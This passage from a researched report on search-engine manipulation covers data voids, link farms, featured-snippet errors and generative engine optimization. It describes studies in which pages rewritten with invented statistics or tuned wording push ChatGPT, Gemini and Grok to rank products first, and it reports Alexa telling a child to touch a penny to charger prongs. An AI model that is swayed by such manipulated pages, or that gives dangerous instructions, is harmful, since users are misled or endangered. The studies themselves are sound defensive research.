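Some of their own figures are more favorable to Google. The share of low-quality pages fell by about a quarter between the first and last waves, and the number of results from unreliable sites fell by more than half, while the total number of results fell by only a quarter. Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) claimed a 45% cut in "low-quality, unoriginal content" that spring, and an average over 1.4 million queries could easily hide an improvement among the lowest-quality results.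 The complaint about false positives is also plausible. Only 54 of the 301 pages with a banner in October had an average quality score of 0.5 or less. But many obscure sites have no quality score, so the other 247 were not necessarily false alarms.

Google's account is therefore probably true, but it explains only why the company dropped a poor detector, not why it didn't replace it. Poor results remained for many of the same queries. "About this result" helps only people who already doubt a source enough to look it up, so it does little for those who trust whatever Google returns. Giving up tools of this kind looked like an invitation to manipulators, boyd told Platformer. In April 2026 Google was still telling people on its help page, *Reliable results on Search*, that they might see the banner.

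### Do warnings help readers?

A banner that few people see may still be useful if it helps those who do. The closest test of this is the last of three experiments in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024). The researchers showed 1,200 Americans imitation Google results about COVID-19. Each person chose a result to click, then rated how much they trusted the source of one result. Some saw no warning, some saw Google's "changing quickly" banner, and others saw a banner the researchers had written, which said that the reputation of the sources was unknown.

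Google's banner had no measurable effect on trust. The researchers' own banner lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. It may also have lowered trust in false results, but too few people rated those for the experiment to show whether it did.

This is a small loss, and the experiment's design makes the result hard to apply to data voids. At least nine of the ten results on every page were accurate, so a warning about the sources was mostly wrong. In a real void, most of the results might deserve distrust, in which case the same drop would be an improvement. The false results were also crude, with claims like "Covid is a hoax", and hardly anyone clicked on them. Nobody in the experiment saw the low-quality banner, although its wording was closer to the researchers' banner than to the "changing quickly" one.

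Other research on warnings and corrections is mixed. In its review of this research, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023) describes two experiments in which a general warning about misinformation made people doubt true headlines. In one of them, specific corrections of false headlines did not have this effect. In a study of elections, however, alerts that search results were biased reduced the results' influence on which candidate people trusted.

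The same review describes an "implied truth effect", in which people who see warnings on some headlines in a list assume that the rest are accurate. If this also happens across results pages, a banner on 54 of roughly 12,000 low-scoring pages could do harm by making the others look approved. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to judge a warning only by its effect on the people who see it.

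### Changing the ranking

Ranking changes avoid these problems because they work without the searcher noticing anything. The best-known case began in December 2016, when Fortune (2016) and others reported that Google's first result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page from Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, that claimed to give ten reasons why the Holocaust didn't happen. On December 20, Google said it had improved its algorithm to surface more credible pages. A spokesperson told Fortune (2016) that the company preferred systemic changes to demoting individual sites.

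The results kept changing. According to Search Engine Land's *Official*, a page from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum first moved to the top on some devices, with Stormfront second. For a few days Stormfront kept returning to first place. Search Engine Land's *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged* recorded that Stormfront then dropped to the second page of results, but was back on the first page, below the museum, on December 27. Mic's *Did the Holocaust happen?* reported that a search on January 10 again showed denial sites at the top.

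One industry observer thought Google had changed nothing and was managing its public image. Danny Sullivan, who wrote both Search Engine Land articles, believed the change was real but rushed and weak, and he expected it to fail on many other rare searches. The general fix Google attempted was hard because it had to correct a tiny number of results without spoiling the rest. People made this search about 300 times a day, compared with 15,000 for "holocaust" and billions of searches overall. Removing the page by hand would have been quicker, but it would not have fixed other searches with the same problem. Critics praised Bing for handling this question well, but it put a denial page first for "was the holocaust a hoax".

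### Filling the void

Meanwhile, people outside Google were changing the same results. John Doherty, a specialist in search engine optimization, built a website designed to rank for "did the Holocaust happen", and Sullivan saw it reach seventh place and at one point second. News stories about the scandal also rose in the results. For a while, Search Engine Land's own article about the problem kept Stormfront out of first place. A Guardian reporter bought an advertisement to appear above the denial site, but it stayed there only as long as someone paid for it. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to Google.

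As Doherty's site shows, filling a data void can work quickly because a rare query has few competing pages. But the new page has to use the searcher's words. In the earlier example of "creeping turf syndrome", the university could publish a page explaining that the "syndrome" is a sales term. That page would match the query as well as the herbicide company's page does, and would rank higher because of its quality.

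Filling a data void with new pages works best when the search phrase doesn't change, because a manipulator can coin a new phrase faster than a museum or newspaper can notice it and write something. A debunking article can also backfire by spreading the phrase to people who had never heard it. Nieman Lab therefore sees the news media as both a remedy for data voids and a cause of them. New pages also can't reach readers who use a "site:" command to limit their search to a different site. *Data Void Exploits* uses simulations to study when filling a void is worthwhile, but a simulation has to assume how the search engine will rank the new pages, and the 2016 results changed in ways that even a journalist who had followed search for twenty years could not explain.

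Somebody also has to find a void before a search engine can fix it. Sullivan thought the Stormfront page had probably ranked well for so long because the people who would have objected to it never typed the question.

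## Can results be manipulated where good sources exist?

A planted page has almost no competition in a data void, but thousands of competent pages compete for a search such as "best headphones". To mislead those searchers, a manipulator must get the engine to select a worse page over better ones. This is harder than filling a void but more rewarding, because many more people type the query.

### Links as votes

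Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, built their search engine around PageRank, a formula that treats each link to a page as a vote for it. Votes from high-scoring pages count for more. On a scale where the average page scores 1, every page gets a base score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of its total score, split equally among the pages it links to.

Under this formula, a page that nobody links to gives 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, to the only page it links to. That is very little, but pages cost almost nothing to make. If a herbicide shop set up a thousand of them, each linking only to the shop, it would gain about 128 points without a link from anyone else. Such a network is called a link farm.

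Google also treated the words of a link as a description of the page it led to, which made "Google bombs" possible. In late 2003, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography on the White House website. The biography became Google's first result for the phrase, although the phrase appeared nowhere in it. Bush's supporters retaliated by linking the same words to pages about his critics. Google was reluctant to change results by hand, and in January 2007 it adjusted its algorithm so that such searches mostly returned articles about the prank. Few pages competed for "miserable failure", so the prank resembled filling a data void. Link farms were the greater threat, because they could raise a page's rank even when many pages competed for the same search.

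Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed a defense in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004) in which scores start only from a small set of sites that people have checked and spread from there along links. A farm page that no trusted site links to would then start at 0 instead of 0.15, and a thousand such pages would add nothing to the shop's score.

A defense like this pushes spammers to exploit sites that search engines already trust, and many current rules address this tactic. Google's spam policies forbid buying links to improve a ranking and buying an expired domain to exploit its reputation, for example by putting casino pages on a former elementary school's site. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

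### A year of product reviews

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues followed the contest between spammers and search engines for a year. They wrote 7,392 queries, each combining "best" with a product category, from headphones to anvils, and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from October 2022 until September 2023. For comparison, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages by how well their words match the query.

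They looked mainly for affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when readers click or buy. They also sorted the websites that appeared most often into types, including shops, magazines and spam.

| Search engine | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews | Spam among the most frequent websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
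| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |

In the whole collection that ChatNoir searches, only 2.35% of pages had affiliate links. Most web pages aren't reviews and have nothing to sell, so the contrast with search results is less alarming than it looks. The gap between Google and ChatNoir also arises partly because Google was better at finding reviews. For every 100 review pages, ChatNoir returned about 46 pages with affiliate links, Google 54 and Bing 71.

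The order of the results is more troubling, because pages nearer the top had, on average, more affiliate links and more repetitive wording. Affiliate links don't make a review bad, since careful reviewers earn commissions too, and Bevendorff and colleagues didn't test whether the recommended products were any good. But they did find spam sites near the top, some with hundreds of affiliate links on a page. Even the two researchers who sorted the websites disagreed a dozen times about whether a site was a magazine, a "review farm" that churns out shallow lists, or plain spam.

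Several spam sites disappeared from the results after Google's ranking updates of August and September 2022, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell. It fell again after updates in February and April 2023, but affiliate pages slowly became more common again between updates. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, so the answer to the title's question was roughly "no" on that measure. However, wording became more repetitive on all the engines.

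Google told Fortune (2024) that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect search overall. That is true, but product reviews are a good place to look for manipulation because they can be profitable.

Less than two months later, Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced new spam policies. The current policies cover several practices the study had found. Some of the spam sites had probably once belonged to other people, which falls under the rule on expired domains. Many magazines ran a separate section of weak product reviews, and Google now acts against outside content that a site hosts mainly so that the content benefits from the site's ranking. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't penalize such pages manually, but may rank them separately from the rest of the site.

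Google has continued to release updates. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, counted four spam updates in 2026 by early October. Southern (2026), in *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out*, reported another broad ranking change in November.

### Writing for the model

Manipulators of generated answers can try to influence what the language model takes from a page, as well as whether the page is retrieved. Aggarwal and colleagues named this practice in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). They gave a model five sources for each question, rewrote one, and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to text near the top. Adding citations, quotations or statistics raised this measure by up to 40%, while stuffing the page with keywords, an old search trick, didn't help. Low-ranked pages benefited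 most. When the rewriting added citations, the measure rose by 115% for fifth-ranked pages and fell by 30% for first-ranked pages.

Generative engine optimization can be harmless. A page that cites its sources may deserve more attention than one that doesn't. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes a system that learns what models favor in a page and rewrites pages to match. In the paper's tests, this increased the pages' visibility more than earlier methods did, without making the answers worse.

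These experiments gave the rewritten page directly to the model. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticizes this setup because, on the web, a search system might never have retrieved the page or ranked it high enough to reach the model. In its simulation, which includes retrieval and ranking, the gains from rewriting can disappear.

The most recent test, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), used live chatbots. Kong, Wang and colleagues invented 80 brands in obscure categories such as the "active-layer thaw-bed planter" and published six product pages for each. The six products had identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One page kept the original description and reviews, and the researchers rewrote each of the other five with a different optimization method. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to read all six pages and rank the products.

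If wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. Text revised with CORE, a method that repeatedly rewrites text in response to how models rank it, came first 76% of the time on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. The original text came first 2.5%, 0% and 10% of the time on the same three models. CORE had an advantage on ChatGPT because its developers tuned the text using ChatGPT's rankings, but its text also came first most often on Grok and Gemini.

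The results were much less stable for individual brands. Any two of the systems agreed on the best product for only about half to two-thirds of the brands. CORE's results on Gemini also varied with the order of the links. With equal prices, CORE won 82.5% of the time when the links were shuffled, but only 24% when they followed one fixed order and 29% when that order was reversed. Shuffling should give a rate between those last two, so something else was affecting Gemini's choices, and CORE's lead there is less secure than it appears from the main figures.

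Another method adds statistics and lets the rewriting model make them up. An automated check flagged unsupported numbers in all 80 of its descriptions, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". ChatGPT still ranked these products 3.2 on average, compared with 5.3 for the accurate originals. Kong and colleagues could catch the invented numbers because they had written the specifications, but a search engine often has nothing comparable to check a page against.

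This sort of rewriting doesn't always work. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same descriptions and reviews as plain text, it ranked the original first more often than any other version, and CORE's version had the lowest average rank. But Kong and colleagues supplied the text or the links in every test, so they measured how the systems choose among pages, not whether the systems would have found those pages. The pages also had no independent reviews to compete with, though real products usually have them.

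### Companies that rank themselves first

In the most common form of generative engine optimization, a company publishes a list of the best products in its field and puts its own first. According to the trade news site PPC Land, search marketers noticed in May 2025 that AI Overviews were citing these lists as authoritative. *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, a study by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, examined 26,283 source URLs and found that recently updated "best" lists were the most prominent type of page in ChatGPT's sources.

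Self-promoting lists may be becoming less effective. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Lily Ray collected AI Overviews for 100 queries about business software on three dates between April and June 2026. The overviews cited companies' self-promoting lists 323 times, but in 224 of those cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that wrote the list. For "best help desk software", one overview cited a list in which Pylon ranked itself first, but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which Pylon had listed as alternatives. Rijo reported that Ray's figure for such omissions had reached 83% by October.

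Ray believes that Google has separated the decision about which pages to cite from the decision about which products to recommend. Agreement among the cited pages would be a simpler explanation. Suppose an answer draws on lists from five help desk companies, each of which ranks itself first and includes Zendesk because readers expect it. Zendesk then has five mentions, and each of the five companies has one. A model that relied only on agreement would recommend Zendesk, even without any new defense against self-promotion. Ray's first overviews date from April 2026, so they can't show whether Google changed something before then.

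Evidence on ordinary search rankings also conflicts. Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional 'best of' listicles* reported Ray's finding that several software companies with many such lists lost 30–50% of their search visibility in early 2026. Ray acknowledges that most of the affected sites had also mass-produced pages with AI, which could explain the losses. Grow and Convert, a marketing agency, replied that its clients' lists still ranked well. Both have a commercial interest, since Ray advises companies that Google has demoted and the agency writes lists for its clients.

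Google has been slow to say plainly what it forbids. In April 2026 a spokesperson said the company knew about low-quality lists and worked to combat them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026). On May 15 Google extended its spam policies to cover attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land noted that this applied existing rules to generated answers and added no new ones. The policies still don't mention self-promoting lists. A rule against them would be hard to write, because a company may sincerely think its product is the best and is allowed to say so.

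Google's other statements have been warnings. Its guide for website owners advises against seeking "inauthentic mentions" of a product across the web, saying they help less than people think. In October, Google's John Mueller said that its systems would eventually catch up with tactics like these lists (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*), which suggests that they hadn't yet. In November, Google's marketing account told companies' marketing chiefs to stop publishing "top 10" lists, according to *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example* (Southern, 2026).

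### Machine-written sources

Language models have also made it cheaper to produce the pages that answers draw on. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged about 16% of the cited pages. The share was highest for questions about the environment.

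A machine-written page can be accurate, and a detector can make mistakes, so this doesn't mean that 16% of the sources were bad. We also can't tell from this figure whether generated answers rely on such pages more than ordinary results do. Allaham and Diakopoulos give one reason they might. Reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation do, so a chatbot may have fewer good pages to choose from than a reader.

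One AI system can also repeat another's errors by citing machine-written pages. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray describes asking Perplexity for search industry news and being told about Google's "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", which had not happened. Perplexity had cited two machine-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Months later, ChatGPT and AI Overviews were still describing the update's effects, although they seemed able to identify it as fictional when Ray questioned them further.

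Ray's working theory is that a model invents a detail in one article, and automated websites then publish rewritten versions of it. An answer engine finds several pages that agree and states the detail as fact. Other websites can then base more pages on that answer.

Agreement between sources is good evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose each of three pages has a 10% chance of making the same mistake. If their writers worked separately, the chance that all three make it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If two copied the first, the chance is one in ten. A system that counts copied pages as separate confirmations will greatly overestimate the chance that they are right.

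The invented update was somewhat like a data void, because nobody writes articles about events that didn't happen. But Google announces its real updates, so a system could have exposed the error by checking those announcements, though not by counting the pages that agreed.

### Does the ranking still protect the answer?

AI Overviews draw on Google's ordinary index, so they can't retrieve a link farm that Google has removed from it. Two decades of work against link spam therefore still protect the retrieval step, and the simulation in *SAGEO Arena* suggests that clever wording alone often won't get a page retrieved.

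However, a page no longer has to rank first to have an effect. Few people open the eighth search result, but a model can process the eighth page as easily as the first and may be more likely to draw on its wording. Overviews often cite sites from outside the first page of results, so manipulators only need to get a page into the set the model processes, which is easier than outranking every good page.

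Having more sources also limits the influence of any one of them, as Pylon's list shows. This protection depends on having enough other independent sources, and query fan-out can weaken it by splitting a popular question into narrower ones. Many people have written about help desk software, but a search for help desk software for dental offices may return little except sellers' own lists. Google says that mass-producing pages for such variations to manipulate its answers breaks its spam rules, but a single page written for one variation may not.

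Some systems try to choose better sources. When Ray asked a paid version of ChatGPT about a real Google update in 2026, it added the names of two respected specialists to its searches and limited some searches to those specialists' own pages. This kept out the machine-written articles that Ray had found on the same subject. It worked because the model could already identify trusted specialists on search engines, which it may not be able to do for dental software.

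## Why did featured snippets give wrong answers?

A featured snippet can be wrong even when nobody has manipulated the results and good pages rank at the top. Google has to decide whether a query has a short answer, pick a page and copy the right passage from it, and it sometimes got each of these steps wrong. In several of the best-known cases, a correct answer was further down the same results page or on the page Google had copied from.

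### Which searches get a snippet?

Google says it shows a snippet when its systems determine that a specific passage on a relevant page can give people the answer they want. It has not published how they determine this, so researchers have had to infer it from queries that produced snippets. Strzelecki and Rutecka found that 10.6% of these queries in their Polish data contained a question word such as "what", "how" or "when". Another group, 17.3%, contained an attribute, most often "symptoms", "definition" or "recipe", and 1.7% contained a superlative. About 70% fit none of these groups. Many of those were probably just the names of things, for which the start of a Wikipedia article serves as a definition.

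Google evidently gave single answers in featured snippets even on matters of taste. Strzelecki and Rutecka argue that questions, attributes and superlatives all call for an answer with an "unambiguous and undeniable value", which is true of the highest mountain. But the most common superlative at the start of a query was the Polish for "prettiest", with 210 queries, while the two most common forms of "longest" had 119 between them.

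The data included only queries that had produced a snippet, so they can't show how much a question word raises the chance of getting one. *The Snippets Taxonomy in Web Search Engines* (Strzelecki and Rutecka, 2019), a companion study of 50,000 queries, found that queries with snippets tended not to be commercial. That may be one reason few of the notorious errors look like spam. Danny Sullivan, who had collected bad snippets for years, wrote in Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem* that most of those he reviewed did not seem to come from deliberate attempts to fool Google. He blamed bad guesses by Google's software.

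### A conspiracy theory in the box

In March 2017, after President Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of wiretapping him, Sullivan asked Google whether Obama was planning a coup. According to TechSpot, the snippet read that Obama "may in fact be planning a communist coup". The text came from a website called Secrets of the Fed, according to 9to5Google's *Fake news in Featured Snippets, and thereby Google Home*. The predicted date of the coup was the end of Obama's term, which had passed six weeks earlier. An ABC News story debunking the rumor appeared further down the same results page.

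Google later explained that it had not given enough weight to the authority of sources on "such rare and fringe queries". That explanation, which resembles a description of a data void, is partly right. But the query can't have been very rare that weekend, because Google's search box was suggesting it to people who typed "Is Obama". A good page also existed, and Google had ranked it high enough for Sullivan to see it, but showed the conspiracy theory above it in the featured snippet.

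The Outline's *Google’s featured snippets are worse than fake news* found a snippet that presented a Monty Python joke as fact. In 2014, Google named Obama king of the United States, using an article from the right-wing site Breitbart. Search Engine Land reported the mistake, and Google then began taking the same answer from that report and was still doing so in 2017. An article that ridicules a claim contains much the same words as one that makes it, so a system that relies on matching words can easily confuse the two.

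Limiting snippets to respected sites would have prevented only some of these errors. When Sullivan asked whether Trump was paranoid, the snippet said that Trump was paranoid and mentally ill. It came from an opinion piece in Slate, which Sullivan thought would pass any reasonable test of authority.

### The right page, the wrong words

In October 2021 a Twitter user reported Google's featured snippet for "had a seizure, now what?" The snippet advised holding the person down, putting something in their mouth, giving CPR during the seizure, and offering food or water before they were alert, according to PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*. The page Google had copied from listed these as things not to do. The Verge, a technology news site, confirmed the error, which had disappeared by the end of the year.

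The source was correct, but Google had dropped the words "Do not" from the list, so better ranking could not have prevented the error. If the page printed "Do not" once, as a heading, a system that copied only the items below it would turn every warning into an instruction. Strzelecki and Rutecka say that list snippets usually gave recipe ingredients or the symptoms of a disease. A list of ingredients still makes sense without its heading, but readers could be harmed if they follow a list of things to avoid that has lost its heading.

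Google can also copy the wrong part of a page. For a time, it answered "How did the Romans tell time at night" with sundials, even though the page it quoted said the Romans used water clocks at night. Google explained that sundials were a near-match, an answer to the broader question of how the Romans told time. Its systems looked for the same answer on many pages before featuring it, and more pages discussed sundials than timekeeping at night.

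The same preference for well-covered subjects may explain an error that PhoneArena describes. Someone searched for orthostatic hypertension, a rise in blood pressure on standing up, and Google returned information about orthostatic hypotension, a fall in blood pressure that is much better known. A reader could easily miss the difference in spelling, and a treatment for one condition could harm someone with the other.

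### Questions that had no single answer

Featured snippets gave wrong answers first because Google showed them for questions that have no good short answer. Google itself gave the clearest example of a question with a false premise, "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln". The snippet gave the correct date of the assassination and accurate information about it, but it was still misleading because answering with a date implied that Snoopy, a cartoon dog, had killed Lincoln.

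Other false premises are more plausible than the one about Snoopy. The Outline describes a lecture on the Ku Klux Klan by Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University. A student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman doubted it, but another student looked it up and said that Harding and four other presidents had all belonged. Google had taken this from an article on a Nigerian news site, which had copied it from another website. The article cited only a Christian nationalist writer and the Klan's own site. According to a museum in Harding's former home, the Klan invented the story about him. The evidence on Harry Truman is less clear because he did meet with Klansmen, but Shulman thought no president had been a member.

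Shulman wanted Google to reply that there was no evidence for the claim. But historians rarely write pages listing presidents who were not in the Klan, just as they seldom framed pages around the question "did the Holocaust happen?" Of all snippet errors, wrong answers to false-premise questions are therefore the closest to data voids. The Snoopy example shows that snippets can also get these questions wrong when the source is good and there are plenty of accurate pages.

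Other questions have two defensible answers, and for these the snippet depended on the searcher's wording. People who search "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" want the same information, but Google admitted in 2018 that its snippets for the two queries contradicted each other. Its systems favored text that closely matched the query, and a page arguing that reptiles make good pets matches the first query more closely.

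### One name for eighteen districts

*Searching for Representation* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021), the most thorough audit of misleading snippets, tested whether people in California could use Google to find their representative in Congress. This question has a definite answer, but it depends on who is asking. Lurie and Mulligan first asked 150 people to look up their own representative and write down what they had typed. Many had entered a city, a county or only the state. The researchers then built queries on these patterns for 146 zip codes, 117 towns and other places, and 36 counties. They collected 1,803 results pages in early May 2020 and repeated the searches about a week later.

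A top result counted as likely to mislead if it named only one California representative and that person was either the wrong one or one of several. In the first round, 211 top results met this standard, and in the second, 210 did, or about 12%. Among the first-round results, 16% of the 990 snippets were likely to mislead, compared with 7% of the 813 ordinary results that came first on their pages. The rates in the second round were nearly identical.

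Comparing snippets with ordinary links is a little unfair to snippets. A link often names nobody, so it can't mislead anyone by this definition, although it doesn't help them either. But having to give an answer where a link can leave the question open is also the main weakness of a snippet.

Searches for the representative of Los Angeles County often produced a snippet about Jimmy Gomez. He represented part of the county, but so did 17 other people. If each of the 18 districts held an equal share of the county's residents, the answer would have been wrong for 94% of them. For the city of San Diego, which had five districts, the snippet usually named Scott Peters of the 52nd district.

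Lurie and Mulligan think Google preferred Peters because Wikipedia's summary of his district, the 52nd, mentioned "San Diego" so often. About 70% of the snippets in the first round and 80% in the second came from Wikipedia, often from the summary at the start of an article. The summary for the 52nd mentioned "San Diego" seven times, in the names of neighborhoods, suburbs and colleges. The one for the 53rd, which also covered part of the city, mentioned it twice in its first two sentences. Wikipedia's editors had probably made the page for the 52nd ideal for the search engine by accident. They explained in the summary that the district covered only the coastal and central parts of the city, but the snippet left that out.

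The researchers found no Wikipedia article that gave a wrong name for a representative, although some named only one of several. They also found no signs of manipulation, such as an advantage for one party. They concluded that these queries were not data voids, because authoritative information existed and Google was failing to show it. Every representative had an official website, and the House of Representatives ran a tool that found the right one from a zip code and, where necessary, a street address. The tool was the top result for about 6% of the searches, but its entry in the results gave no names, so Google could not copy an answer from it.

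The correct response to "San Diego representative" is to ask for the searcher's address, but a featured snippet can only show copied text. Google already provided address forms for finding a polling place. For representatives, it relied on searchers to know that a city might have several districts, which many people looking up their representative would not have known.

### Answers read aloud

Snippet errors became harder to avoid when Google's voice assistant began reading snippets aloud. John (2017) reported in *Google Home Served Up Conspiracy Theories About Barack Obama* that the BBC journalist Rory Cellan-Jones had asked his Google Home speaker about the coup and recorded it repeating the conspiracy theory. Anyone who typed the question could scroll down to ABC News, but, as TechSpot pointed out, the speaker gave no option to hear other answers.

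A smart speaker can't sensibly read out ten links. Eric Enge, whose marketing agency Stone Temple studied snippets, told The Outline that a device that answers by voice gives only one answer, so that answer has to be right. Google noted in its defense that the speaker names the source and that the Google Home app links to it. But "According to Secrets of the Fed" does little to warn someone who has never heard of the site. Sullivan suggested that the assistant begin with "Here's our best guess" instead.

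Amazon's Alexa, asked the same question about Obama, replied that it couldn't find an answer, according to Android Authority. Alexa relied more on databases and vetted sources, which made it less likely to repeat nonsense but also less useful. When Sullivan wondered whether his guinea pig could eat grapes, Google Home told him immediately. He thought its much wider range of answers was an advantage over Alexa that Google would never give up. He proposed that Google drop snippets from typed searches and keep them only for spoken questions, where people need a single answer.

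Alexa's answers were not always cautious either. In December 2021, a 10-year-old girl asked it for a challenge, and it told her to plug a phone charger halfway into an outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs.

### How often were snippets wrong?

These cases became news because they were absurd or dangerous, so they are weak evidence of how accurate snippets usually were. Google cited a 2017 test in which Stone Temple found 97.4% of snippets and related answers to be accurate. The related answers included facts from the Knowledge Graph, which The Outline called very reliable, so the rate for snippets alone was probably lower. Sullivan put Google's traffic at over 5 billion searches a day, with snippets on about 15% of them, or 750 million. If only 2.6% of those were wrong, people would still have seen about 20 million wrong snippets a day.

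Featured snippets mostly came from sound sources. Wikipedia, the largest source in the Polish data, supplied about twenty times as many snippets as the next site, a health portal. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Scull, which found that snippets for health questions came mainly from reliable websites such as the Mayo Clinic's. This is good evidence that Google seldom picked a conspiracy site, but weaker evidence that the answers were right, because both the seizure list and the San Diego snippet came from pages without a factual error.

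Quality also depended on the type of question. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018) scored the quality of Google's answers in *Evaluation of Google question-answering quality* and found that "where" questions got better answers than "how" questions, according to the same review. This makes sense, since a place fits into a few words, while instructions depend on their order, conditions and warnings. It also helps explain the gap between Stone Temple's error rate of under 3% and the 16% that Lurie and Mulligan found, because Lurie and Mulligan chose a subject on which a short passage often can't give the whole answer.

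A passage can also give the wrong impression of the page it comes from. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) measured this for ordinary snippets, the short descriptions under links. Lurie and Mulligan mistakenly cite it as a study of featured snippets, but the problem of choosing a few lines from a long page is similar. The researchers ran 88,745 searches on American politics in October 2018. They scored words and phrases from −1 to 1 according to whether Democratic or Republican politicians used them more, then compared each snippet's average score with its page's. Between 54% and 58% of the snippets leaned the same way as their page but more strongly, and 19–24% leaned the opposite way.

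The researchers doubted that Google had intended this. Its software tended to select text near the top of a page, where journalists tend to put the most partisan terms and quotations. But some of the effect would occur even if the software selected lines at random. Suppose a page contains 30 equally strong partisan terms, 18 Republican and 12 Democratic, which gives it a score of 0.2. A snippet containing one of those terms, selected at random, would score 1 60% of the time, exaggerating the page's slant, and −1 40% of the time, reversing it. The real snippets had one or two such terms on average, while the pages had 30 to 52.

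The percentages also cover at most a third of the snippets. The rest could not be scored because the snippet or the page had no strongly partisan wording. The study is better evidence that a few lines represent a page poorly than that Google's snippets were generally partisan.

### What Google changed

At first Google mostly fixed snippets one at a time. After a Guardian writer reported in December 2016 that searching "Are women evil?" produced a snippet with an affirmative answer, Google removed the snippet by hand. In April 2017 it added more ways to report bad snippets and told its quality raters, the people it pays to assess results, to mark hoaxes and conspiracy theories as low quality (Poynter, 2017).

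Google's policy says that snippets on civic, historical, medical and scientific subjects shouldn't contradict expert consensus. Lurie and Mulligan objected that Google used this standard to remove snippets, not to choose them, and relied on the public to find violations. Someone who looks up their representative and believes the wrong name has no reason to report it. Sullivan worried that the people who would object to the coup snippet or the Stormfront page never run the searches that bring them up.

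In 2018 Google published a long defense of featured snippets. It admitted the worst failures and said its systems had become better at recognizing when results were prone to low-quality content, in which case they might show no snippet. For near-matches like the sundials, Google was considering a label showing which question the snippet answered. For contradictions like the one about reptiles, it was exploring showing more than one snippet. Google soon began showing multiple snippets for queries with several possible meanings and planned to extend this to people seeking guidance, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Multifaceted Featured Snippets Focuses On Multi-Intent Queries*.

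Google made more ambitious changes in August 2022, when it began using a language model called MUM to compare snippets with other high-quality pages. This included the callout, the few words in large type above the passage. For the time sunlight takes to reach the Earth, the callout was "8 and ⅓ minutes", and MUM could check whether other good sources agreed even if they phrased it differently. Google was now using consensus to choose answers as well as to remove them. Search Engine Roundtable noted that this did not affect the ranking of the links below.

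A check of this kind should catch a claim like the Obama coup, which reputable sources contradicted, but it would be less effective against the other errors. Plenty of good pages agree that Jimmy Gomez represented Los Angeles, so consensus would confirm an answer that was wrong for most of the county. The date of Lincoln's death would also pass the check. Good sources may not agree about reptiles. And because the check applied to the callout, it could still miss an omitted condition or "do not" in the passage underneath.

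Google separately trained its systems to detect false premises, and said it now showed snippets 40% less often in such cases, which means about 60% of those snippets still appeared. It did not disclose how many there had been, or how often the new system withheld a correct answer to a valid question. Google described the change as showing fewer snippets, but Search Engine Land understood that Google would ignore the false claim about Snoopy and give the accepted facts about the assassination, which is close to what the faulty snippet had done.

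## Do people believe what appears at the top?

Since 2015, researchers have tested how many people believe a wrong answer at the top of a results page. They altered search results, showed them to volunteers and asked what they thought afterward. The volunteers' opinions usually shifted toward whatever the altered results favored. How far they shifted depended on what the volunteers already knew, and some of the best-known figures overstate the effect.

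### Reordering the links

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". The claim became politically prominent, and Epstein (2023) appended the paper to testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

In the experiments, Americans used an imitation search engine to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, candidates in Australia's 2010 election whom few of them knew. Every group could reach the same 30 pages, but the order differed. One group saw pages favoring Gillard at the top, another saw pages favoring Abbott there, and a third saw the two kinds alternate. In the largest version, with 2,100 people, the researchers disguised the bias by swapping one high result for one that favored the other candidate. Fewer than 9% of the people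 with biased results noticed the bias.

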